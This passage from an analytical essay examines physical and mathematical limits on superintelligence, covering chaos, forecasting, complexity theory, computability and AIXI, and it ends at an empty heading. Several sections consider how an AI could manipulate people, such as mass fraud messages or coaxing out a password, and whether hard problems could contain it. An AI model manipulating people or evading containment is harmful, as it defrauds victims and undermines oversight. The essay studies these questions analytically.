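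Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) describes detailed simulations in which tiny errors scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, starting where moist air rises and releases heat. The disturbance then spreads out in waves and reaches the planet's largest weather patterns after about two weeks. When Selz and Craig reduced the starting errors in a physics-based model, its forecasts at first stayed useful for steadily longer. Once the errors were below about a tenth of their present size, each further cut helped less, and the useful range levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The figure depends on how much error one tolerates, and other physics-based studies have found 15 to 20 days.

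Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit. They used GraphCast, a neural network that learned to predict the weather from decades of past records, and they worked backwards from weather that had already happened:

1. They took the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given moment in 2020 and let GraphCast forecast from it.
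2. They compared the forecast with what the weather did next.
3. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, using the same mathematics that trains neural networks.
4. They made those changes and repeated the process, beginning with two-day forecasts and lengthening them three days at a time.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of the year. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times they continued to 32 days, and those forecasts stayed useful by meteorologists' standards for 27.5 days.

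Nobody can forecast this way, because the second step uses weather that a forecaster hasn't seen yet. The experiment is meant to show that a good enough starting state exists. Vonich and Hakim argue that if one does, the large-scale weather must be predictable for at least that long.

Finding such a state in time would still be very hard. The gap between two nearly identical GraphCast forecasts about doubles each day, so a forecast that stays accurate for 30 days needs some features of its starting state to be right to roughly one part in a billion. The changes Vonich and Hakim made were no bigger than the usual errors in weather records, but they had to be extremely precise, and the longer runs needed numbers with twice as many digits.

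A more basic objection is that GraphCast may be easier to predict than the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig gave six AI weather models starting errors a thousand times smaller than today's. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early growth at all, which would imply that forecasts could reach indefinitely far ahead. In others, including GraphCast, small errors did grow quickly, but because of computer rounding errors rather than storms. In two of these models, the growth disappeared on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer models also struggle to capture the rapid early growth of very small errors.

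Vonich and Hakim reply that this may not be a fault. Their adjusted forecasts followed the real weather, not another run of the same model, so perhaps small errors affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz thought.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer a different explanation. AI models learn from coarse records that leave out small, fast processes such as individual storm clouds. A model can learn the average effect of those processes without picking up the errors they cause. To test this, they compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps had learned from more detailed records, and its small errors grew much more like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only two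 days.

Vonich and Hakim's own tests weaken their case further. In the original study, they also gave their adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. The improvement peaked at 21% on the fourth day, compared with 62% in GraphCast, so many of the changes had compensated for GraphCast's own errors. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. Over ten days this cut the error by 76%, compared with 79% from changing the starting state in the same tests. If adjusting either the model or the starting state in hindsight improves a forecast about equally, the improvement doesn't show that anyone has found the true starting state. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit.

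Two weeks therefore remains the best-supported limit on daily weather prediction, though a month cannot be ruled out. Present AI models give useful forecasts for about nine days, so a two-week limit is less than twice what machines already achieve. The gap is far larger in computation, where present computers are many orders of magnitude below the limits.

AI weather models also show the danger of declaring limits too early. People had accepted an older estimate that forecasting from past records alone, with no equations, would take about 10³⁰ years of data. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today, so it applied only to that method. Neural networks need only about 40 years of records because they learn general patterns instead.

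Chaos also leaves averages largely predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting the statistics of chaotic systems, but add that in some systems the statistics, including averages, also shift unpredictably.

### Chaos in the brain

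Heninger and Johnson suspect that people are partly chaotic too. If a superintelligence can't predict how someone will respond to what it says, it will find that person harder to manipulate.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of chaos in the nervous system. Single neurons can fire steadily, rhythmically or chaotically. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash the same way. Above nine flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. Brain activity recorded during an epileptic seizure is clearly chaotic and loses about one bit of predictability every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, knowing the brain's state a billion times more precisely (about 30 more bits) would extend a prediction by only 9 to 15 seconds.

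The evidence for chaos in ordinary brain activity is mixed, and researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise. If chaos operates at every scale from atoms up to behaviour, the random motion of molecules can change what a person does in ways no outside observer could foresee. If it is absent at some scale, for example because groups of neurons average out the noise from individual ones, behaviour may be much easier to predict. AI Impacts thinks chaos probably does operate at every scale in at least some important parts of the brain, some of the time.

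Even if that is right, it rules out less than it seems to. Much of what people do is easy to predict, such as who will turn up for work tomorrow. And a manipulator rarely cares about one particular person's next thought. If one person in a thousand would fall for a fraudulent message, a machine that sends it to 10,000 people will almost certainly find a victim, though it can't predict who that will be.

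The same reasoning applies to copying a brain into software. Heninger and Johnson warn that chaos might force such a copy to include details as small as proteins or even atoms. That would be true if the copy had to do exactly what the original would have done, but a copy that only has to think and behave like the same person could probably replace the unpredictable details with random numbers.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

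In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think that chance limits performance in many areas and that skilled people are already close to that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and use simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

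The forecasting prediction seemed likely to hold when it was made. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed every AI system, and it expected AI to pass them by the middle of 2027. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's changing set of questions. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

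*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that events have already falsified their predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. For forecasting, it is safer to say that events soon will. A tie with the best human forecasters doesn't show that AI can meaningfully outperform them, since a ceiling just above human level would also produce a tie. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that tournament results are not strict head-to-head tests. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI equals or beats top forecasters on standard questions, but that experts still think it is worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

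There are two reasons to doubt that the limit on forecasting is just above human ability. First, people differ greatly in skill. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well below the limit, and it would be a coincidence if the best forecasters had reached it exactly. Second, AI can do a week's research in half an hour, an advantage that doesn't depend on better judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes one system that read election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

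Accuracy scores also make the remaining room for improvement look smaller than it is. Contests often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that, on the best evidence available, an event has a 70% chance. Someone who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who says 60% will average 0.22, only slightly worse. But if a prediction market charges 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar when the event happens, the first forecaster can buy it and expect a return of 17%.

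Some AI forecasters make money like this. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. One such win proves little, because thousands of people bet and the losers don't make the news. FutureSearch, a rival company, gained a more ordinary 6% over about three months. Preseen's other founder, who has a product to sell, expects AI to dominate such markets soon, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

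Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most experiments ask people to sacrifice little or nothing, for example by agreeing with a claim or giving a £20 bonus to charity. A 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to meeting this objection. Volunteers earned money for correct answers to a quiz while a partner, either another person or an Anthropic model, tried to talk them into a particular answer. The human persuaders were also paid to succeed, but the model was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the listener money. However, the stakes were small, the human persuaders had no special training, and the listeners didn't know they were acting against their interests. No ethical experiment can test whether AI is better than a professional fraudster at ruining someone, so this prediction may take longer to settle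 than the one about forecasting.

### Steering instead of predicting

These limits all apply to a machine that predicts the future from a single observation of the world, but a machine that acts can keep observing.

Suppose an AI wants the pinball to bounce between the disks 1,000 times. Each bounce multiplies any error by five, so if the AI launches the ball and leaves it alone, its aiming error must be 5¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller than the error it can accept at the end. That number has 699 digits, and no physical measurement comes close to that precision. But if the AI can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course, the error never grows beyond half a millimetre. Each correction has to make up for only one bounce, so later corrections are no harder than earlier ones.

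Chaos even helps, because it magnifies the machine's nudges as well as its errors. Moving the ball by a thousandth of a millimetre shifts its position six bounces later by 1.6 centimetres.

This works only if the machine can measure and act before the error grows too large. If its corrections arrive three bounces late, the error will have grown 125-fold. AI Impacts argues that nobody could completely control a brain, because that would take corrections more than once a second, some of them at microscopic points inside the skull. A con artist needs less control. He watches the victim's face, changes his story when it isn't working, and needs only one result, such as learning a password. A machine could do the same in conversation.

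An agent can also stay out of chaotic situations. Heninger notes that professionals play pinball this way. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flipper, so it seldom goes near the disks. Chaos limits how long anyone can predict a ball among the disks. Heninger concludes that it also limits a player's ability, but the score depends on the whole table, and players who avoid the disks can reach very high scores. Engineers similarly design roads so that traffic flows smoothly instead of trying to predict every jam.

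Finally, a competing agent only has to be better than its rivals. A player who wins 55% of rounds can't say who will win the next one, but will be ahead after 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. Casinos make money this way from games whose outcomes nobody can predict.

Together these replies defeat the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level. Prediction still matters, though, because some decisions allow no corrections, such as launching a missile or releasing a new organism. In a single decisive contest, the 55% player has only a 55% chance of winning. Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable. At rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses by rolling a die will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third, whether the opponent is a child or a superintelligence. A plan that depends on 20 events in a row, each 90% likely, succeeds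 only 12% of the time unless someone can repair it along the way. Chaos is therefore a better reason to doubt stories in which a machine foresees everything years ahead than stories in which it keeps adjusting its plans.

### Wolpert's proof

Chaos makes prediction fail because measurements are imperfect, so it would not stop the demon Laplace imagined, which has perfect measurements. In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), the physicist David Wolpert proved that even this demon cannot predict everything if it is part of the universe it predicts.

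Wolpert considers all possible histories of a universe that contains a device. Someone can set up the device to address a question, and it then answers yes or no. The setup and the answer are physical events, so they are part of the history. The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer in every history that contains the setup.

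The device cannot correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?", because both yes and no would be wrong. So for every device there is at least one fact that it cannot infer. The argument resembles the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

A second result concerns two devices that people can set up independently. Suppose each could always infer the other's answer. Someone asks the first whether the second will answer yes, and asks the second whether the first will answer no. The first is right only if their answers match, and the second is right only if they differ. Both can't be right, so at least one of the devices cannot infer the other. A universe could therefore contain at most one such device that predicts all the rest.

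The proof assumes nothing about chaos, quantum mechanics, memory or the speed of light. It would hold under any laws of physics, so it would apply even to a strongly godlike machine inside the universe. It assumes that the device's answer is part of what there is to predict, so it wouldn't apply to an observer outside the universe. It rules out a guarantee of being right, but it doesn't rule out being right nearly all the time. The result about two devices also assumes that their setups are independent, so the contradiction would not arise if the laws of nature never let anyone ask those two questions together.

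The proof matters most for a real machine when the machine is predicting something that responds to its predictions, such as a rival machine or a person who has decided to do the opposite. The proof guarantees only that each device has some question it can't answer correctly, and such questions may be few and unimportant. A machine could fail on the question about its own answer and still predict every bounce of the pinball, if nothing else prevented it.

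## Problems too large to search: limits from mathematics

A machine fails to predict where a pinball will go because it lacks information. Other problems are out of reach even with complete information, because there are too many possible answers to try. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of a set of cities once, given the distances between them.

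There are only 12 possible round trips through five cities. For *n* cities there are (*n* − 1)!/2, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. That gives 181,440 round trips for ten cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. Estimates put both the computing the visible universe has had time for and the computing a civilisation could still do at about 10¹²⁰ steps. If a machine could check one round trip per step, that would be enough to check every round trip through 81 cities, but not through 82.

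Satisfiability problems grow in a similar way. A 3-SAT problem has a row of on-off switches and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. There are 2ⁿ settings of *n* switches, and 2³⁹⁸ is 6 × 10¹¹⁹, so 10¹²⁰ steps of brute force are enough to check every setting of only about 400 switches. In a year, a one-gigawatt AI data centre could check every setting of 105 switches, and Lloyd's ultimate laptop could do the same for 193. A universe with a thousand times more computation in it would raise the limit of about 400 switches by ten.

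### The shortest tour of Sweden

People have solved the shortest-route problem for far more than 81 cities. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and in May 2004 a team of researchers proved that no route is shorter, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. The computation took the equivalent of 85 years on one computer of the time, or roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ clock cycles.

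The team calculated lower bounds, which are lengths that no route can be shorter than, rather than checking the routes one by one. The simplest kind of bound is half the total of the distances from each city to its two nearest neighbours. Every tour must be at least this long because it has two legs at each city, and the bound can be calculated without listing any tours. With much stronger bounds, a program can split the possible tours into groups and discard a group once its bound is longer than the best route found so far.

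By June 2003 the lower bound was 855,528 units, and Helsgaun's route measured 855,597. Any better route could therefore be at most 69 units shorter, less than a hundredth of a percent. Closing that gap took nearly another year and showed that Helsgaun's route was the shortest possible.

The limit of 400 choices therefore applies only to a machine that has no shortcut. Whether a problem has a shortcut is a mathematical question, and the answer matters far more than the exact size of the physical limit.

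### P, NP and the hardest problems in NP

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some program always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. Researchers call such programs efficient. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check efficiently.

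In this form, the salesman's problem is whether there is a tour no longer than a given length. A tour within that length is a short proof that the answer is yes. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof that the answer is no, which is why proving that the Swedish route was the shortest was so much harder than measuring it.

Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true, meaning that answers that are easy to check are always easy to find. It can take decades to find an efficient method. Mathematicians knew by the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP, but three computer scientists in Kanpur didn't show that it is in P until 2002, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts.

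The travelling salesman problem and 3-SAT are both NP-complete, which means that they are in NP and a program can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into either one. An efficient method for either would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), such a method could plan global shipping, break state-of-the-art encryption and automate theorem proving.

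The next table shows the largest input that 10¹²⁰ steps could handle at different rates of growth, ignoring memory.

| Steps needed for an input of size *n* | Largest *n* |
|---|---|
| *n*² | 10⁶⁰ |
| *n*³ | 10⁴⁰ |
| *n* to the power log₂ *n* | 1 million |
| 2ⁿ | 398 |
| (*n* − 1)!/2 | 81 |
| *n*¹⁰⁰ | 15 |

A machine using a method that takes *n*² steps for a problem with *n* switches would run out of matter to store the problem long before it ran out of steps. With a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, it would reach the physical limit while *n* was still small, and doubling its speed would let it handle only one more switch.

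The last row shows that an answer to P versus NP might not settle what machines can do. A method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps would prove that P equals NP but would be useless. A method that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps is too slow to count as efficient, so it could exist even if P and NP are different, yet it could handle a million switches. Nicky Mouha, a cryptographer formerly at the US standards agency NIST, says in Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, that if P equals NP, almost all cryptography is breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

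### Hardness as a cage

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, uses complexity theory to argue against fears of superintelligence. The word "intelligence" has no mathematical definition, so no theorem establishes what an "intelligent" system can or can't do. Hardness does have a mathematical definition, and it is a property of the problem. It therefore applies to every possible method of solution, whoever or whatever devises the method, and to every machine that works like the computers we know how to design.

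The essay then argues that hard problems are everywhere, giving as examples finding the shortest tour, satisfiability, and packing a bag with the most valuable items it can carry. According to Pebblebed, hard problems would limit a superintelligence even while it was only thinking, just as they limit people. People who imagine a superintelligence usually grant it unlimited computing power and discuss only whether it could act on the physical world. The essay adds that anyone who wanted to contain it could build further barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, and concludes that extreme measures against AI research are unjustified.

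Raye agrees in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that if P and NP differ, they differ for every reasoner. A superintelligence might have better rules of thumb than people, but it could not move a problem into an easier complexity class.

That much is correct. If P and NP differ, no machine will ever have an efficient method that finds the best answer to every travelling salesman problem. But the essay's step from "no efficient method for every case" to "boxed in" is weak. People plan deliveries, design chips and schedule airlines without such a method. A superintelligence and its human rivals face the same hard problems, and nothing in complexity theory shows that human performance is near the limit.

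Cryptography is also a special case, because cryptographers choose problems that seem hard for nearly every randomly chosen key. P and NP could differ even if only a few strange cases were hard, so a proof that they differ would not show that any code is safe. And a machine that couldn't break a good code might still talk someone into revealing the password.

### Good answers instead of the best one

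Genewein and colleagues qualify worst-case bounds by noting that approximate answers often take much less computation than exact ones. Two of Pebblebed's three examples illustrate this. For the bag, efficient methods can guarantee a value within 1% of the best, or within any other percentage the user picks. The same is true of tours between points on a flat map.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Communications of the ACM that we are heading for "Optiland", his name for a world where we gain many of the advantages of P = NP without losing cryptography.

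Satisfiability is harder to approximate. Suppose that every condition involves three different switches. A random setting breaks a given condition only if all three switches are wrong, which happens one time in eight, so it meets 87.5% of the conditions on average. In the 1990s Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any higher share, such as 88%, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when some setting meets all the conditions. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can guarantee more than the random average of 87.5% for the worst lists of conditions.

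In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which extends results of this kind to many other problems. The conjecture concerns lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns on a clock with *p* hours. In Dana Moshkovitz's summary (Aaronson, 2026), if *p* is large enough, finding a set of values that satisfies just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some set satisfies 99% of them.

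One consequence concerns Max Cut, the problem of dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Guaranteeing more has now been proved NP-hard, and the OpenAI release also included direct proofs of this for Max Cut and a wide family of related problems. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) describes a three-hour lecture in which Moshkovitz explained how the new proof gets past the point where earlier attempts got stuck.

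This is the best mathematical support for Pebblebed's view so far. If P and NP differ, no superintelligence could efficiently guarantee a better division than a method from the 1990s does. But this limit concerns only the worst networks, and programs often do much better on the networks people use in practice. A superintelligence might be very good at recognising which kind of network it was facing.

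### What happened to the assumptions in 2026

Theorists have often been unable to prove that a problem is hard, so they have had to assume it. They pick a problem for which no one has found a faster method in decades, assume that none exists, and show that a faster method for some other problem would also give a faster method for the first. In 2026 AI systems refuted several of these assumptions.

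The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network of *n* points, and textbook methods take about *n*³ steps. Theorists had assumed that no method could lower either exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the algorithm and later verified the main results in the proof-checking language Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended the algorithm.

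The discovery used theorists' earlier hardness results, which showed how to translate 3SUM and shortest paths into a question about finding triangles in a network. At the time this was evidence that the triangle question was hard, since a fast method for it would have given fast methods for the other two problems. Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle question by adapting an old way of multiplying grids of numbers so that it skips unneeded entries. Because of the translations, this also gave faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many other problems.

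The gains are far too small to matter in practice. For a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The input would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the new method halved the work. In 10¹²⁰ steps, the faster method could handle only 6% more numbers than the textbook one.

Other researchers soon built on the result. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, found a simpler method and refuted the matching assumption for sums of five, seven and every larger odd count of numbers. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) notes that many hardness results in geometry still hold if one replaces the 3SUM assumption with another unproved one.

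The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, fell later in October. It stated that the steps needed for 3-SAT grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *εn*, for some fixed number *ε* above zero. If *ε* were 0.1, for example, every ten extra switches would at least double the work. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations by OpenAI and Anthropic. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the matter as settled. Up to a constant factor, the exponent in the new algorithms is

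*n* × log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

so the exponent per switch shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, and no fixed *ε* can work. It shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the factor multiplying *n* is 0.97 for a million switches and still 0.43 for 10¹²⁰ of them, before counting a large constant. Impagliazzo and Paturi are now helping to run a public examination of the algorithms, and Eurasia Review reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published another argument against the hypothesis in November.

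In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. Even after his improvements, the most favourable case he considers needs about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, or 3 × 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT in general, he estimates that the problem would need 2 to the power 8.6 billion switches. The highest estimate of the visible universe's memory is 10¹²⁰ bits, so nobody could write down a problem on which this algorithm would save any time. He also proved that a broad class of similar algorithms can't help with 3-SAT in general below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

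Mathematicians mainly wanted to know how many other hardness results depended on the refuted hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues show that most of these results need only a slight change to rest instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990. It is equivalent to saying that the exponent for 3-SAT can't fall to *n*⁰·⁹⁹ or any other fixed power of *n* below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this assumption.

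One example is finding the shortest tour of cities on a flat map. Under the old hypothesis, the exponent in the running time can't be much smaller than √*n*, which the best exact methods already achieve up to a constant factor. Under the older one, it still can't fall to *n*⁰·⁴⁹. If the constant factor in the exponent were 1, 10¹²⁰ steps would be enough to find the shortest tour of 159,000 cities in the worst case. If it were 10, they would be enough for about 1,600 cities.

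The new algorithms don't speed up every hard problem either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that they carry over to tasks such as finding the largest group of people who are all strangers to one another, but they don't obviously help when the chosen points must form one connected network.

These results weaken Pebblebed's appeal to expert opinion. The essay acknowledges that P versus NP is open but adds that all serious people who study it believe the classes differ. Most of them also believed the 3SUM hypothesis, largely because decades of attempts to refute it had failed, and those failures were evidence of the limits of human researchers as well as of the problem's difficulty. But the 2026 results only changed the exact exponents, and each problem turned out to be only very slightly easier than people had thought.

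### Is P different from NP?

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson noted that OpenAI's October release did not include a proof, and said this was "surely not for lack of trying".

The closest result so far came on 23 November, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the central example. The determinant of a two-by-two grid of numbers is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 grid, both are sums of more than six billion products. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, but the new theorem shows that the permanent has none that uses only additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must eventually exceed every fixed power of the grid's size.

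Unlike the hypotheses that were disproved, this limit is proved, so no future machine working within those rules can get past it, however intelligent it is. But the limit doesn't settle the salesman's problem. The algebraic version of that problem is to compute a formula with a separate term for every possible tour, and a program that only has to find one short tour doesn't need that formula.

Experts disagree about how close an answer is. Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ may not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a 2026 blog post, Fortnow wrote that he doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, whether from people, machines or both. One reason he gives is that efficient programs can work in very strange ways, and a proof would have to rule out all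 of them.

### The halting problem

Some limits on computation don't depend on any conjecture. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever.

Suppose someone had written such a tester. A programmer could write a second program that runs the tester on the second program's own code and does the opposite of the result. It loops forever if the tester's output is "stops", and stops if the output is "runs forever". The tester is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. Faster hardware makes no difference, and only a machine that could somehow complete infinitely many steps would avoid this limit.

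The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. It doesn't rule out knowing the answer for any particular one, and people can easily see that many programs stop. It also isn't quite the right limit for real machines, because their memory is finite. An isolated machine with *m* bits of memory can be in only 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Watching it for that long would therefore show whether it stops. But for a machine with just 400 bits, enough to store 50 letters of text, this could take more than 10¹²⁰ steps, which is longer than physics would allow anyone to watch.

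Rice's theorem extends Turing's proof from whether a program stops to every other non-trivial question about what programs do. Raye concludes that one superintelligence could in general find out what another will do only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running it. Proofs are still possible for particular programs, and engineers have already written compilers and the core of an operating system with proofs of how they behave. To earn others' trust, a machine could come with a similar proof, although one hiding its plans would not.

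### Gödel's theorem

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that mathematics has a similar gap. If a program can recognise a list of axioms, and the axioms are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and never lead to a contradiction, then they can't be used to prove every true statement about whole numbers. They also can't be used to prove that they never lead to a contradiction.

For a long time the known examples looked artificial. Busy Beaver numbers provide a more concrete one. Turing's imaginary computer has a fixed number of internal states and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape. Among such machines with *n* states that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps any of them takes. BB(5) is 47,176,870. In October 2026 Jeffrey Ketchersid used Claude agents to show that BB(10) already exceeds Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in ordinary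 notation.

In 2016 Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the value of BB(8000). Their machine searched for a counterexample to a statement about networks that the axioms can't prove. Later researchers used a more direct machine, which searches for a contradiction in the axioms themselves and stops only if it finds one. If the axioms could establish the value of BB for that machine's number of states, they could also prove that the machine never stops, because it would still be running after that many steps. That would prove the axioms' own consistency, which Gödel showed they can't do unless they are inconsistent. Aaronson reports that a rapid series of improvements in October 2026, made with AI help, brought the number of states down to 230.

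A superintelligence that used those axioms would therefore never prove the value of BB(230). It could prove more by adopting stronger axioms, but these would also leave some truths unprovable, and it couldn't use the old axioms to prove that the new ones were consistent. Raye infers that no mind can verify its own soundness. This applies to people too, and it doesn't prevent one mind from being far more reliable than another.

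In practice, a mathematician is more likely to fail because a proof is hard to find than because none exists. Whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is a problem in NP, because a program can check a written proof quickly. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how fast a machine could find proofs of limited length. A fast enough method wouldn't contradict his incompleteness theorem, but it would find every proof short enough for a person to read.

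### AIXI, the ideal that no computer can run

The remaining limit concerns intelligence itself, on one definition of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent by how well it does across every world that a computer could simulate:

score = sum over all worlds of 2⁻ᴷ × (the total reward the agent can expect in that world)

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the world. A world whose program is ten bits longer therefore counts 1,024 times less. AIXI, an agent that Hutter had designed earlier, has the highest possible score. It works as follows:

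1. It starts with every computable world as a hypothesis, and gives simpler worlds a higher probability.
2. After each observation, it drops the worlds that don't fit and adjusts the probabilities of the rest.
3. It considers every possible plan and takes the action with the highest expected reward over all the worlds that remain.

This handles exploration automatically, because an experiment is worth doing whenever what it teaches is likely to bring more reward later.

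No computer can run AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without producing the next observation. By Turing's theorem, no general method can identify all of these programs. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the exact score of a person or a machine.

Computable approximations exist, and they improve with more computing power. The crudest runs every program up to a set length and stops each one after a fixed time. Each extra bit of length doubles the work, so even at one step per program, 10¹²⁰ steps would cover only programs of up to 398 bits. Genewein and colleagues think that training a large model to predict huge amounts of text may be a much more practical approximation, because the model learns regularities without listing every program that could produce them.

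AIXI is also the best only on average. A specialist can beat it in a particular world, and the weights in that average depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure *K*. Since AIXI isn't computable, it isn't part of any of the worlds it considers, so the original version can't represent itself as a physical object that someone might damage or switch off. Researchers have begun to extend the theory to agents that are part of their world.

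Real machines could in principle come close to the top of the scale. If later rewards count for less, as in many versions of the theory, then only a limited stretch of the future matters much. A finite table listing the right action for every series of observations over that stretch would score almost as high as AIXI, and an ordinary computer could look actions up in it. Turing's theorem rules out a general method for working out such a table for any desired closeness to AIXI. Physics rules out storing most such tables, since each extra yes-or-no observation at least doubles the number of entries.

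## Computing with time travel: would new physics lift the limits?

Charles Stross's novel *Singularity Sky* (2003) features a machine, the Eschaton, that computes by sending information into its own past. According to the review in Strange Horizons, it announces its existence by scattering nine-tenths of humanity across thousands of light years and thousands of years of the past. It then forbids anyone else to send information into the past. This protects the Eschaton from rivals who could otherwise prevent it from ever existing.

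A closed timelike curve is a path that leads into its own past. The equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, have solutions that contain such curves, but nobody has found one in nature or knows how to make one. According to Aaronson's 2005 survey of exotic ways to compute, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, these curves would allow signals faster than light and violations of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The known laws therefore do not bind the Eschaton, so it counts as strongly godlike.

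### A loop that has to agree with itself

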